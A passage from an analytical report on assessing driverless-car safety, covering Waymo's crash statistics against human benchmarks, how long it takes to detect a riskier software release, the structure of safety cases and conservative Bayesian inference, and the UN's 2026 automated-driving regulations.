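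Waymo's count is stricter than the claim in most respects, since it includes injuries that nobody reported to the police, pedestrians who were not crossing, and collisions that no reference driver could have avoided. It is more lenient in that it counts a crash that injures two pedestrians only once and leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. For example, if the Waymo car made another driver swerve into a pedestrian but touched neither of them, the injury would not appear in the comparison. The human benchmark also leaves out such cases, because police data don't list vehicles that nothing hit.

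Seven is also far too few to divide into groups. If blind and partially sighted people accounted for 2% of the benchmark, human drivers would have injured about two of them over this distance. A fleet that injured them as often as human drivers do would have about a 16% chance of injuring none, and one that injured them twice as often would have about a 2% chance. We therefore can't tell from the record so far whether they share the benefit.

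### Fatal crashes

At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Zero or one fatal crashes for Waymo's cars over the same distance would be good evidence that they are in fewer than human drivers. With two, the evidence would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Waymo counts fatal crashes among the serious ones and does not publish a separate figure for them. It says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, but Waymo's cars had covered only about 50 million miles without a driver by then. Human drivers would on average have been in about one fatal crash over that distance, so finding none is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer.

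There has since been at least one. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash happened after the period covered by the latest data, in a city the comparison does not yet include.

Waymo also cites a simulation that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it depends on a simulator and a list of past events, and road data are supposed to make both unnecessary.

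### How the human benchmark is built

The percentages depend as much on the human benchmark as on the car. Waymo builds it in four steps:

1. Its researchers take police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
2. They count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A fleet's rate is naturally of the second kind, so the human rate has to be too.
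3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives more, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.
4. For injury crashes, they correct for those that nobody reports to the police. An official estimate puts these at 32% of the total, so they divide the police count by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half.

The correction for underreporting is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every injury it learns of and human drivers often don't. But it is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the benchmark falls from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%. For pedestrians, the advantage falls from 93% to 89%. The serious-injury and airbag benchmarks don't include this correction.

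Weighting the benchmark by district makes more difference than correcting for unreported crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area without weighting its districts and got 1.27. Much of the gap probably arises because Waymo's benchmark reflects driving in the dense city, while theirs reflects driving across a wide area of suburbs. The weighted figure is the fairer comparison for a car that operates mostly downtown. But because the benchmark varies by city, the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles don't measure how much better the car drives in one than in the other. Waymo's own injury rates are 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, a far smaller difference than the one between the benchmarks.

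Some mismatches remain. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. None of the cities has much snow, so the comparison doesn't measure how safely Waymo drives in it.

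### Hit from behind

Waymo's advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, where its cars had 88 injury crashes compared with a benchmark of 169, a reduction of 48%. At intersections, they had 15 compared with a benchmark of 404, a reduction of 96%. Front-to-rear collisions therefore make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of the benchmark.

The comparison ignores fault, which explains most of this result. In every front-to-rear crash between two vehicles, one vehicle strikes the other. A car that never struck another vehicle but was struck as often as the average car would have half as many of these crashes as average, which is close to Waymo's 48%.

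Outside researchers have confirmed the pattern. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars struck another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 65% less to 3% more. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined rear-end crashes across all American operators that involved a tow, an airbag or a significant injury. In these crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while human drivers struck and were struck equally often.

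A car that is hit can still be partly at fault, for instance if it brakes hard for no good reason. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers would hit them more often than they hit human-driven cars, and neither study found a sign of that. The data can't rule out that Waymo's cars do it occasionally.

Counting crashes regardless of fault produces some odd entries. Waymo reported to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that in June 2026 an SUV hit one of its cars from behind at high speed while the car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, seriously injuring the SUV's driver (reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In July, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing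 a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo uses the worst injury in the whole sequence of collisions, so the woman's injuries would count even though its car never touched her.

This strengthens the evidence for the claim about people crossing, because an analyst who removed the collisions that a reference driver could not have avoided would count seven pedestrian crashes or fewer. But the unfiltered count is a poor guide to what engineers should fix, since the car could do little about many of the crashes in it.

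### Studies by Waymo, an insurer and outsiders

The methods behind these figures come from a series of papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It was the first study of driverless cars to reach statistical conclusions about serious injuries, and the first to break crash rates down by type. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types. The study did not show that they did better in all 11, because some types had too few crashes to show a difference either way.

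Insurance claims are another measure of safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. These are third-party liability claims, so they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. Compared with human drivers in recent models, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the difference is not mainly due to Waymo's cars being newer.

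Waymo employees wrote the first of these studies and worked on the second, so the IIHS analysis matters more than its smaller sample would suggest. Teoh and colleagues started from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Until 2025 these included even slight physical contact, so the researchers read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case; otherwise, all three discussed it. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes that all companies reported on public roads, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo without a driver.

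The resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% with a margin from 60% to 75%. It varied a good deal between cities:

| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

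The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it means almost nothing. Across all four cities, the reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS did not adjust for unreported crashes the way Waymo did, and did not weight districts by how much Waymo drove in them.

The independent evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is much thinner. IIHS found one police-reportable Waymo crash involving a pedestrian. That puts Waymo's rate 76% below the human rate, but with so little data the true rate could be anywhere from 97% lower to 69% higher. IIHS found three crashes involving cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, again with a very wide margin of error. These results neither contradict nor confirm Waymo's later figures.

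The method also relies on descriptions that the companies wrote. Jang gave similar descriptions to a language model and compared its answers with the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. People may read more sceptically, but they can't recover a fact that the company left out. In 7.5% of the crashes with a coded injury, the description never mentioned the injury, so the model rated the crash as too minor to report.

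### Operators that publish no mileage

Crash counts without mileage can make cars seem to be getting less safe when they are not. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crashes per mile fell.

Federal rules require American companies to report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo publishes driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts ten police-reportable crashes by Zoox from 2021 to 2024 and 50 by Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but neither count can be turned into a rate. Tesla's robotaxis lack a comparable figure for the same reason. Tesla's statistics for its driver-supervised system aren't a substitute, because they measure the software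 together with a person who is meant to correct its mistakes. The federal rules don't apply to the robotaxis that Chinese companies run in China, so a comparison there would need local crash reports, mileage and a human benchmark from the same streets.

California is a partial exception, because its regulators collect mileage from companies that operate there. Chen and Shladover (2024) used these data in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* to compare Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. At the time, Waymo had reported about a million driverless miles and Cruise about 750,000. Waymo's current benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates is about four injury crashes per million miles, and a serious one every five million. Records as short as Waymo's and Cruise's therefore mostly show how often the cars have minor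 collisions.

Jang tried to avoid the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. This method can be used for every operator, but it can't show whether any of them is safe, because a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

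There is good evidence about one company, Waymo. It doesn't apply to other companies just because they also call their cars driverless, and Teoh and colleagues warn against applying it even to Waymo's own cars in places where the company hasn't yet operated.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver of British law. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show how its cars affect current road safety, and that mileage data for a stricter benchmark are not readily available.

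Suppose that impaired and distracted driving accounted for 10% of the miles and half of the crashes that injure pedestrians. Over Waymo's distance, the remaining drivers would have had about 52 such crashes, compared with 93 for average drivers and seven for Waymo. To match even the upper limit of Waymo's interval, careful drivers would have to avoid about 85% of the pedestrian crashes that average drivers have, which is possible but would be surprising. The evidence that Waymo's cars meet the British standard for pedestrians is therefore fairly strong, though it is indirect and comes from American streets.

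An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes than an occupied one even if it drives no better. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In Jang's sample of more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one. If every driverless car in the sample had been occupied, the share of crashes with injuries would have been about 1.6 times as high. Applying that factor to Waymo's 183 injury crashes reduces its advantage from 82% to about 72%.

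Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. I find this convincing. The objection also hardly applies to pedestrians, since they are outside the car.

Excluding freeways narrows the safety claim more than it distorts it. Waymo's researchers have prepared for a wider comparison by calculating separate human benchmarks for freeways and surface streets in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), but Waymo still has too few freeway miles to use them. Until it has enough, its record provides no evidence about merging at 100 km/h, and a safety claim that covers freeways needs other evidence.

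A company with an interest in the result supplies the mileage, classifies the crashes and calculates the benchmark, which raises a question of trust. Waymo replies that NHTSA can act against companies that fail to report crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. It also keeps a public log of changes to its methods, with links to its earlier data, so outsiders can check whether a change improved the results.

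Nobody outside Waymo appears to have checked its mileage figures, which IIHS also used. Small errors wouldn't matter, because Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its true injury rate to match the human one. Fraud on that scale would be hard to hide from the regulators who receive its trip data. A subtler bias in the benchmark is more plausible, and could change the result by several percentage points, or by more in a single city.

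### When the software changes

Waymo changed its software and hardware repeatedly over the 271.3 million miles, so the record combines the crashes of every version. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised this problem as one of their objections to relying on road testing.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions when they study safety technology, and that recent software accounts for most of the miles because the fleet has grown so fast. It assesses each new release separately before deployment. Waymo sees the road record as a check on whether that process works, not as certification of the next release. This is sensible, but passengers and pedestrians depend on the process when an update goes out.

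Suppose a new release doubles the rate of serious crashes. The old rate is three in 271.3 million miles, or about one per 90 million. The fleet drives just over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so it would have a serious crash about every 23 weeks with the old software and every 11 weeks with the new. That is about one crash in the first six months if the rate is unchanged and two if it has doubled. Even three crashes would not be conclusive, since the old software would have at least that many in 11% of six-month periods. Four would be convincing, but the new software has only a 20% chance of having at least four in its first six months.

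Analysts can detect a change in the rate of an event sooner if the event is more frequent. The table shows how long the fleet would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that all the cars switch to the new software at once and that analysts know the old rate exactly.

| Crashes with | Old rate at 4 million miles a week | Time to detect a doubling |
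| --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 2.7 a week | 3 to 4 weeks |
| An airbag deployed | 1.2 a week | 8 weeks |
| An injured pedestrian | One every 10 weeks | 20 months |
| A serious injury or death | One every 23 weeks | 4 years |

Doubling is also a drastic change. If a release raised the injury crash rate by 20%, detecting the increase would take more than a year of fleet driving, and by then the fleet would probably be running different software.

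Improvements are just as hard to detect. By December 2025, after 170.7 million miles, Waymo had reported 92% fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, or 35 fewer, which means it had about three. Six months and 100 million miles later, the count was still three. The lack of new crashes could be due to chance rather than better software. At the earlier rate, the fleet would average fewer than two serious crashes over that distance, with a 17% chance of none. Some police reports may also have been missing.

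The total can even hide a new fault that affects only pedestrians. Suppose a release prevents some front-to-rear crashes but doubles the number of injured pedestrians. Pedestrian crashes are about 4% of Waymo's injury crashes, so a 4% reduction in the rest would keep the overall injury rate the same. Analysts would have to watch the pedestrian count separately, and detecting a doubling that way takes 20 months. They can shorten the wait by counting milder events, such as passing too close to a person at speed, or by combining the new miles with evidence from before the release.

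Companies can limit the harm from a bad release by giving it to a few cars first, but this collects evidence more slowly. If a tenth of the fleet gets the new software, those cars drive about 400,000 miles a week, and detecting a doubling in the rate of injury crashes takes about eight months instead of less than one.

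## Combining the evidence into a safety case

A company has to decide whether to release a car, and later each new version of its software, without a long crash record to go on. It may have a proof about the planner, simulation results, a log of encounters, some findings about the network and a few million kilometres of test driving, but none of these alone establishes the claim about people crossing. Companies combine them in a safety case, which explains how each piece of evidence supports the claim so that other people can look for weak points.

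### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence or smaller claims to the claim.

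Suppose a company's evidence is that its car has driven 6 million km in testing without injuring anyone crossing the road. The company claims that the car injures fewer than one such person per 2 million km. Its argument relies on the statistical rule that a clean record must be three times as long as the average distance between injuries, and on the assumption that the test routes resemble the streets where the car will work. Even if the test record is accurate, the claim can be false, for example if the company tested mostly in daylight.

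That possibility is a defeater, a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is sound. The company can rebut a defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim, or openly accept the defeater as a remaining risk. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters an explicit part of the safety case in a method called Assurance 2.0. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the five kinds of step the method allows in an argument. The writer can make an abstract claim concrete, substitute an equivalent or more useful claim, break a claim into smaller ones, calculate, or attach evidence. Side claims justify the steps.

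### A small safety case for people crossing

All the figures in this example are imaginary. The company wants to show that its car drives safely around people crossing the road, and uses each kind of step once:

1. It makes the claim concrete, using the limit of one avoidable, police-reported injury per 10 million km.
2. It substitutes a more convenient claim, the equivalent limit of one injury per million encounters.
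3. It divides the encounters into types that its log already contains and types that are new.
4. It calculates. Familiar types contribute at most 0.6 injuries per million encounters and new types at most 0.2, so the total of 0.8 is below the limit.
5. It attaches the evidence.

| Evidence | What it supports | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof, with a check on board | The car avoids anyone it detects in time who moves at no more than 2 m/s | People it detects late, and people who run |
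| Rare-event simulation | Familiar types cause at most 0.6 injuries per million encounters | Real people may step out more often than simulated ones |
| Log of encounters | 0.8% of encounters are of new types | How the car handles them |
| First 1,200 encounters with new types | The car yielded every time | How often a failure to yield would injure someone |
| Inspection of the network | In 300 scenes with the painted stripes edited out, the car still brakes for the person | Failures in up to 1% of scenes, and features that override the braking |
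| Test driving | No injuries in 6 million km | Injury rates up to five times the limit |

The figure of 0.2 combines two rows of the table. After 1,200 encounters without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the car fails to yield in fewer than one new encounter in 400. If one failure in 100 injures somebody, that limit becomes one injury per 40,000 new encounters. New types account for 0.8% of all encounters.

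The proof and the inspection add no numbers to the sum. The simulation team uses the proof to decide where to look for injuries, which should come only from late detection or from people who exceed the assumed limits. The inspection gives the company reason to expect that the next new type will go as well as the first 1,200, because the car seems to respond to people rather than to stripes. Without the inspection, the total would still be 0.8, but a reviewer would have less reason to believe it.

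Confidence falls when a company adds up partial results. If the limits of 0.6 and 0.2 each have a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low may be as high as 10%. To be 95% confident in both, the company needs 97.5% confidence in each. For the new types, that requires about 1,480 clean encounters instead of 1,200.

A reviewer now raises the defeater that people may step out from behind parked vans more often than in the simulation. Observers at the kerb find that people do this twice as often. If all the simulated injuries come from such encounters, familiar types contribute 1.2 injuries per million, not 0.6, and the claim fails. The company has to make the car pass parked vans more slowly and run the simulation again, or exclude streets with many parked vans from the domain. More test driving in daylight or more edited scenes would not fix the problem.

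The six rows are also less independent than they look. The proof assumes that the car detects people in time, and the simulation uses a model of how often it doesn't. If engineers based both the assumption and the model on the same recordings, and those recordings show few people in dark coats, both are wrong in the same way. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore distinguishes the primary argument, which connects the results to the claim, from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the results.

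### Giving credit for what engineers already know

The company in the example would need 30 million km without an injury to establish its limit from driving data alone, and it has 6 million. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count the company's other evidence as well, without making the result depend on optimistic assumptions.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how probable each possible injury rate is before the driving begins, and updates it with the results. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, point out that engineers can rarely justify such a complete description. When a car has had few or no failures, the details they made up can determine the result. The researchers therefore ask for much less, mainly how confident the assessor is, before any driving on public roads,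 that the car meets its engineering goal. They then use the least favourable prior that fits the answer.

If the car has had no failures, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities. Either the car only just meets its goal, or it is only just worse than the required limit. The confidence that it is within the limit is then at least

*C* = *θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)]

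where

- *θ* is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal;
- *ε* is the rate of harm that the goal allows;
- *p* is the required limit, which is higher than *ε*;
- *n* is the distance driven without a failure.

In the example, the limit is the human death rate from the RAND study and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the car meets the limit. For the same confidence, conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million miles if the prior confidence that the car meets the goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. The table adds results from the same formula for other priors and for the claim about people crossing, with a goal ten times stricter than the limit.

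| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Kilometres without an injury to a person crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million | 57 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 33 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 8.3 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

Driving 6 million clean kilometres raises the company's confidence that it meets the limit from a prior of 90% to about 94%, or from a prior of 50% to only 63%.

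The last row is zero because a company that is already 95% confident needs no driving to reach 95%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time checking the prior than the mileage. If a company sets its prior at 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, it will report 95% confidence after 8.3 million km, but the correct figure is 68%.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing the prior on the fraction of similar systems that, after similar verification, turned out to be free of safety faults in long use. Their best candidate for this approach is a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning, since engineers can verify it by established methods. No such history exists for end-to-end driving models. The backup also cannot protect a pedestrian unless some system in the car has detected her.

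The formula requires far more miles after a failure. In the example with the 90% prior, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the prior allows for a car so safe that it would kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never cause a death during testing, so the least favourable interpretation of a death is that the car is unsafe. The exact requirement depends heavily on the 10¹⁵-mile bound, which few people would think to question. Even without a failure, no amount of driving can support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, because the prior contains no information about rates below that goal.

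The method also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues extend it to new software versions and environments, but the assessor then needs a justified belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the basic method as one way to support a claim about failure rates in a safety case. The writer of a safety case must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If failure-free simulation runs raised the prior from 50% to 90%, the writer can't also cite them as separate support for the result.

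### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are now central to international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains how the two differ in legal force. Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

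The technical content is largely shared. According to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the manufacturer's main duties in the draft of January 2026:

- It must run a safety management system, which means documented procedures and responsibilities for safety from development to the end of the car's life. Independent auditors check the system periodically.
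- It must test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible and where their limits lie.
- It must write a safety case showing that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.
- It must monitor the cars in service, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

Each car must also store data about safety-relevant events in a form that investigators can retrieve.

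The January draft's performance requirements are qualitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", with no rate specified. A manufacturer that wanted to use the limit of one injury per 10 million km would have to propose and defend it. A guidance proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they apply the careful-driver standard. They could compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or combine approaches, and no approach would be preferred.

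The draft kept changing until shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* lists late revisions to the requirements for fallback manoeuvres and data recording. It also reports that the group discussed in May whether "other road user" should include animals, as the organisation Sentient Futures had proposed. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. A safety case that counts harm to road users depends on such definitions.

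### Why the rules contain few pass marks

The UN drafters put less weight on strict tests than on safety cases and monitoring. One reason may be the complexity of automated driving systems. According to a recital in the EU's 2022 rules, this complexity makes performance requirements and tests insufficient without documentation from the manufacturer. Gardner adds that the UN rules are meant not to favor any technology and that no single validation method is enough. The UN texts also have to work both in Europe, where authorities approve a vehicle before sale, and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

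Engineers can tune a car to pass tests they know in advance, which is another good reason to avoid a fixed list. But a pass mark has a large advantage over a safety case, because inspectors can apply it more consistently. Two inspectors who see a car hit the dummy will both fail it, even if they would disagree about whether the remaining risk in a safety case is unreasonable. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations.

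The UN rules still include some tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal on how assessors should choose scenarios for confirmatory testing, which checks the manufacturer's own results. Assessors may start from the system description and the claims in the safety case. For the car in the example, an assessor might test how it handles a child running faster than 2 m/s, because the proof doesn't cover that speed. This is a sensible way to find errors in the safety case but a poor way to find omissions, so the assessor should also choose some scenarios before reading the case.

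### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) legal notice dated 30 July, it will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at about the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote, and Gardner wrote on 7 July that the timing was not yet confirmed, but the legal notice is the better authority.

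According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a favourable vote formally establishes the Global Technical Regulation, and each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. China already has a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Manufacturers may have to write their first safety cases before the official guidance is final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

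### UL 4600 and Waymo's approach

Companies were writing safety cases before the UN required them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is about safety cases. Koopman led the work on its first draft. The standard lists topics a case has to cover, and a company that leaves one out has to explain why, but it sets no pass mark for the car. It also calls for independent assessment and for indicators that show, after release, whether the claims still hold.

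Loba and colleagues write that under ISO 26262, the older standard for faulty electronics, engineers may treat the safety case as paperwork to finish shortly before release. UL 4600 lends itself more to letting the safety case guide development from the start. In the worked example, an engineer who drafted the safety case first would see that it depends entirely on how often people step out into the road, and could send observers to the kerb while the design was still easy to change.

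*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company bases each decision to deploy on a readiness review, in which it compares the system's performance with chosen metrics. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the same metrics on the road. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes a later version of the method as layered, credible and dynamic. The layers are the car's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria separately for each. To assess the credibility of the safety case, Waymo uses its own Case Credibility Assessment to check whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. The case is dynamic because it rests on an acceptable prediction of safety at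 release, and experience on the road then adds confidence.

This design is sound, and Waymo's crash record suggests that earlier decisions under it were good. But Waymo has published only the method, not the full case for a release, so outsiders can't recalculate the prediction for the next release. An outside audit that checks only whether Waymo follows its own procedure would not confirm that the acceptance criteria are strict enough or that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

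### Looking for support instead of faults

People who write a safety case want it to succeed. Loba and colleagues cite a warning that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, and that this bias has contributed to severe incidents, including in aviation. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case should have exposed the danger, but that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

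Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this problem. It requires the writers of a safety case to search for reasons why the car might be unsafe, called defeaters, eliminate them, and record any that remain. This is an improvement if somebody has a motive to find strong defeaters, but a company can fill a case with weak ones, such as the chance that a log file is corrupt, and rebut them all. One remedy is to pay a separate team for every defeater it finds that changes the claim, the design or the domain. A case that has gone through a year of development without any such change deserves suspicion.

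After the safety case is finished, the company uses indicators to check whether its important assumptions still hold. For each assumption, it chooses a measurement, such as how many people per 100,000 encounters step out without looking, and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim that relies on that assumption is no longer supported, even if nobody has been hurt.

### Whether anything is missing

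A reviewer can check every line of a safety case and still not know what its writers left out. A safety case can therefore be incomplete in the same way as a list of scenarios. For example, if nobody thought of the two people with the sofa, the safety case will not include a defeater (a reason the argument might be wrong) about them.

Chen and colleagues, at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, try to make omissions less likely with a template. They divide a car's life into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then subdivide each phase. For every part, the writer of the safety case considers six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The writer enters the results in spreadsheets, and software can draw the finished diagram from them.

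The template helps writers remember topics they might otherwise leave out. Someone who has to write under "measurement" for the testing phase will probably ask whether the simulator's pedestrians match real ones. The template is less helpful for remembering specific events, since a writer can complete the "environment" heading without thinking of furniture. A safety case with something under every heading can also look more complete than it is.

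Reviewers can at least estimate how many defeaters are missing by having two teams list them separately. Suppose one team finds 60, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds, so its 50 are probably about two-thirds of all the defeaters, which puts the total at about 75. Together the teams have found 70, so about five remain. If only 20 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 150, with 60 still to find. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same defeaters, so the teams should have different backgrounds, and one should come from outside the industry.

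Lee and colleagues propose a registry for AI systems in general, in which authorities store and compare approved safety cases. With such a registry for cars, an authority that found a defeater in four companies' cases but not in a fifth's would have a reason to ask why.

### Who gets to see the case

Independent review works only if the reviewer has access to the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority examines the case before the car goes on sale. In the United States, regulators mostly intervene after deployment. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants the regulator or outside experts to evaluate each case, and insists that safety cases should supplement binding safety standards, not replace them.

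Companies have a fair reason to keep parts of a safety case private, since publishing all of it would reveal much about the car's design. This is a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that would keep them confidential. It is harder to give the regulator enough expertise to check the evidence. A regulator with three specialists can't rerun 100 million simulated encounters or search a network for hidden features, and may depend on the manufacturer's engineers to explain their own evidence. Reviewers paid by the manufacturer also have an interest in being hired again.

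A reviewer who does get access should ask for:

- the exact claim, its domain and the software version it covers, along with the version that produced each piece of evidence;
- dated drafts that show whether the company fixed its thresholds and its types of encounter before it saw the results;
- all the defeaters anyone raised, including those that succeeded, and what the company changed in response;
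- the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share;
- the source of any prior confidence, and the distance the car would have to drive if that confidence were 50%;
- raw logs and the use of the simulator, with freedom to choose the scenarios;
- the observation that would make the company withdraw the claim, and the name of the person who can stop the cars;
- the whole calculation, in a form that the reviewer can run with other numbers.

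A reviewer with little time should start with the calculation and change one assumption at a time. In the example of people crossing, increasing the share of new types by 50% raises the total from 0.8 to 0.9 injuries per million encounters, and the claim still holds. If people step out 50% more often than in the simulation, the total is 1.1 and the claim fails, so the reviewer should first check how the company counted people stepping out from behind parked vans.

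## Watching for counterexamples after release

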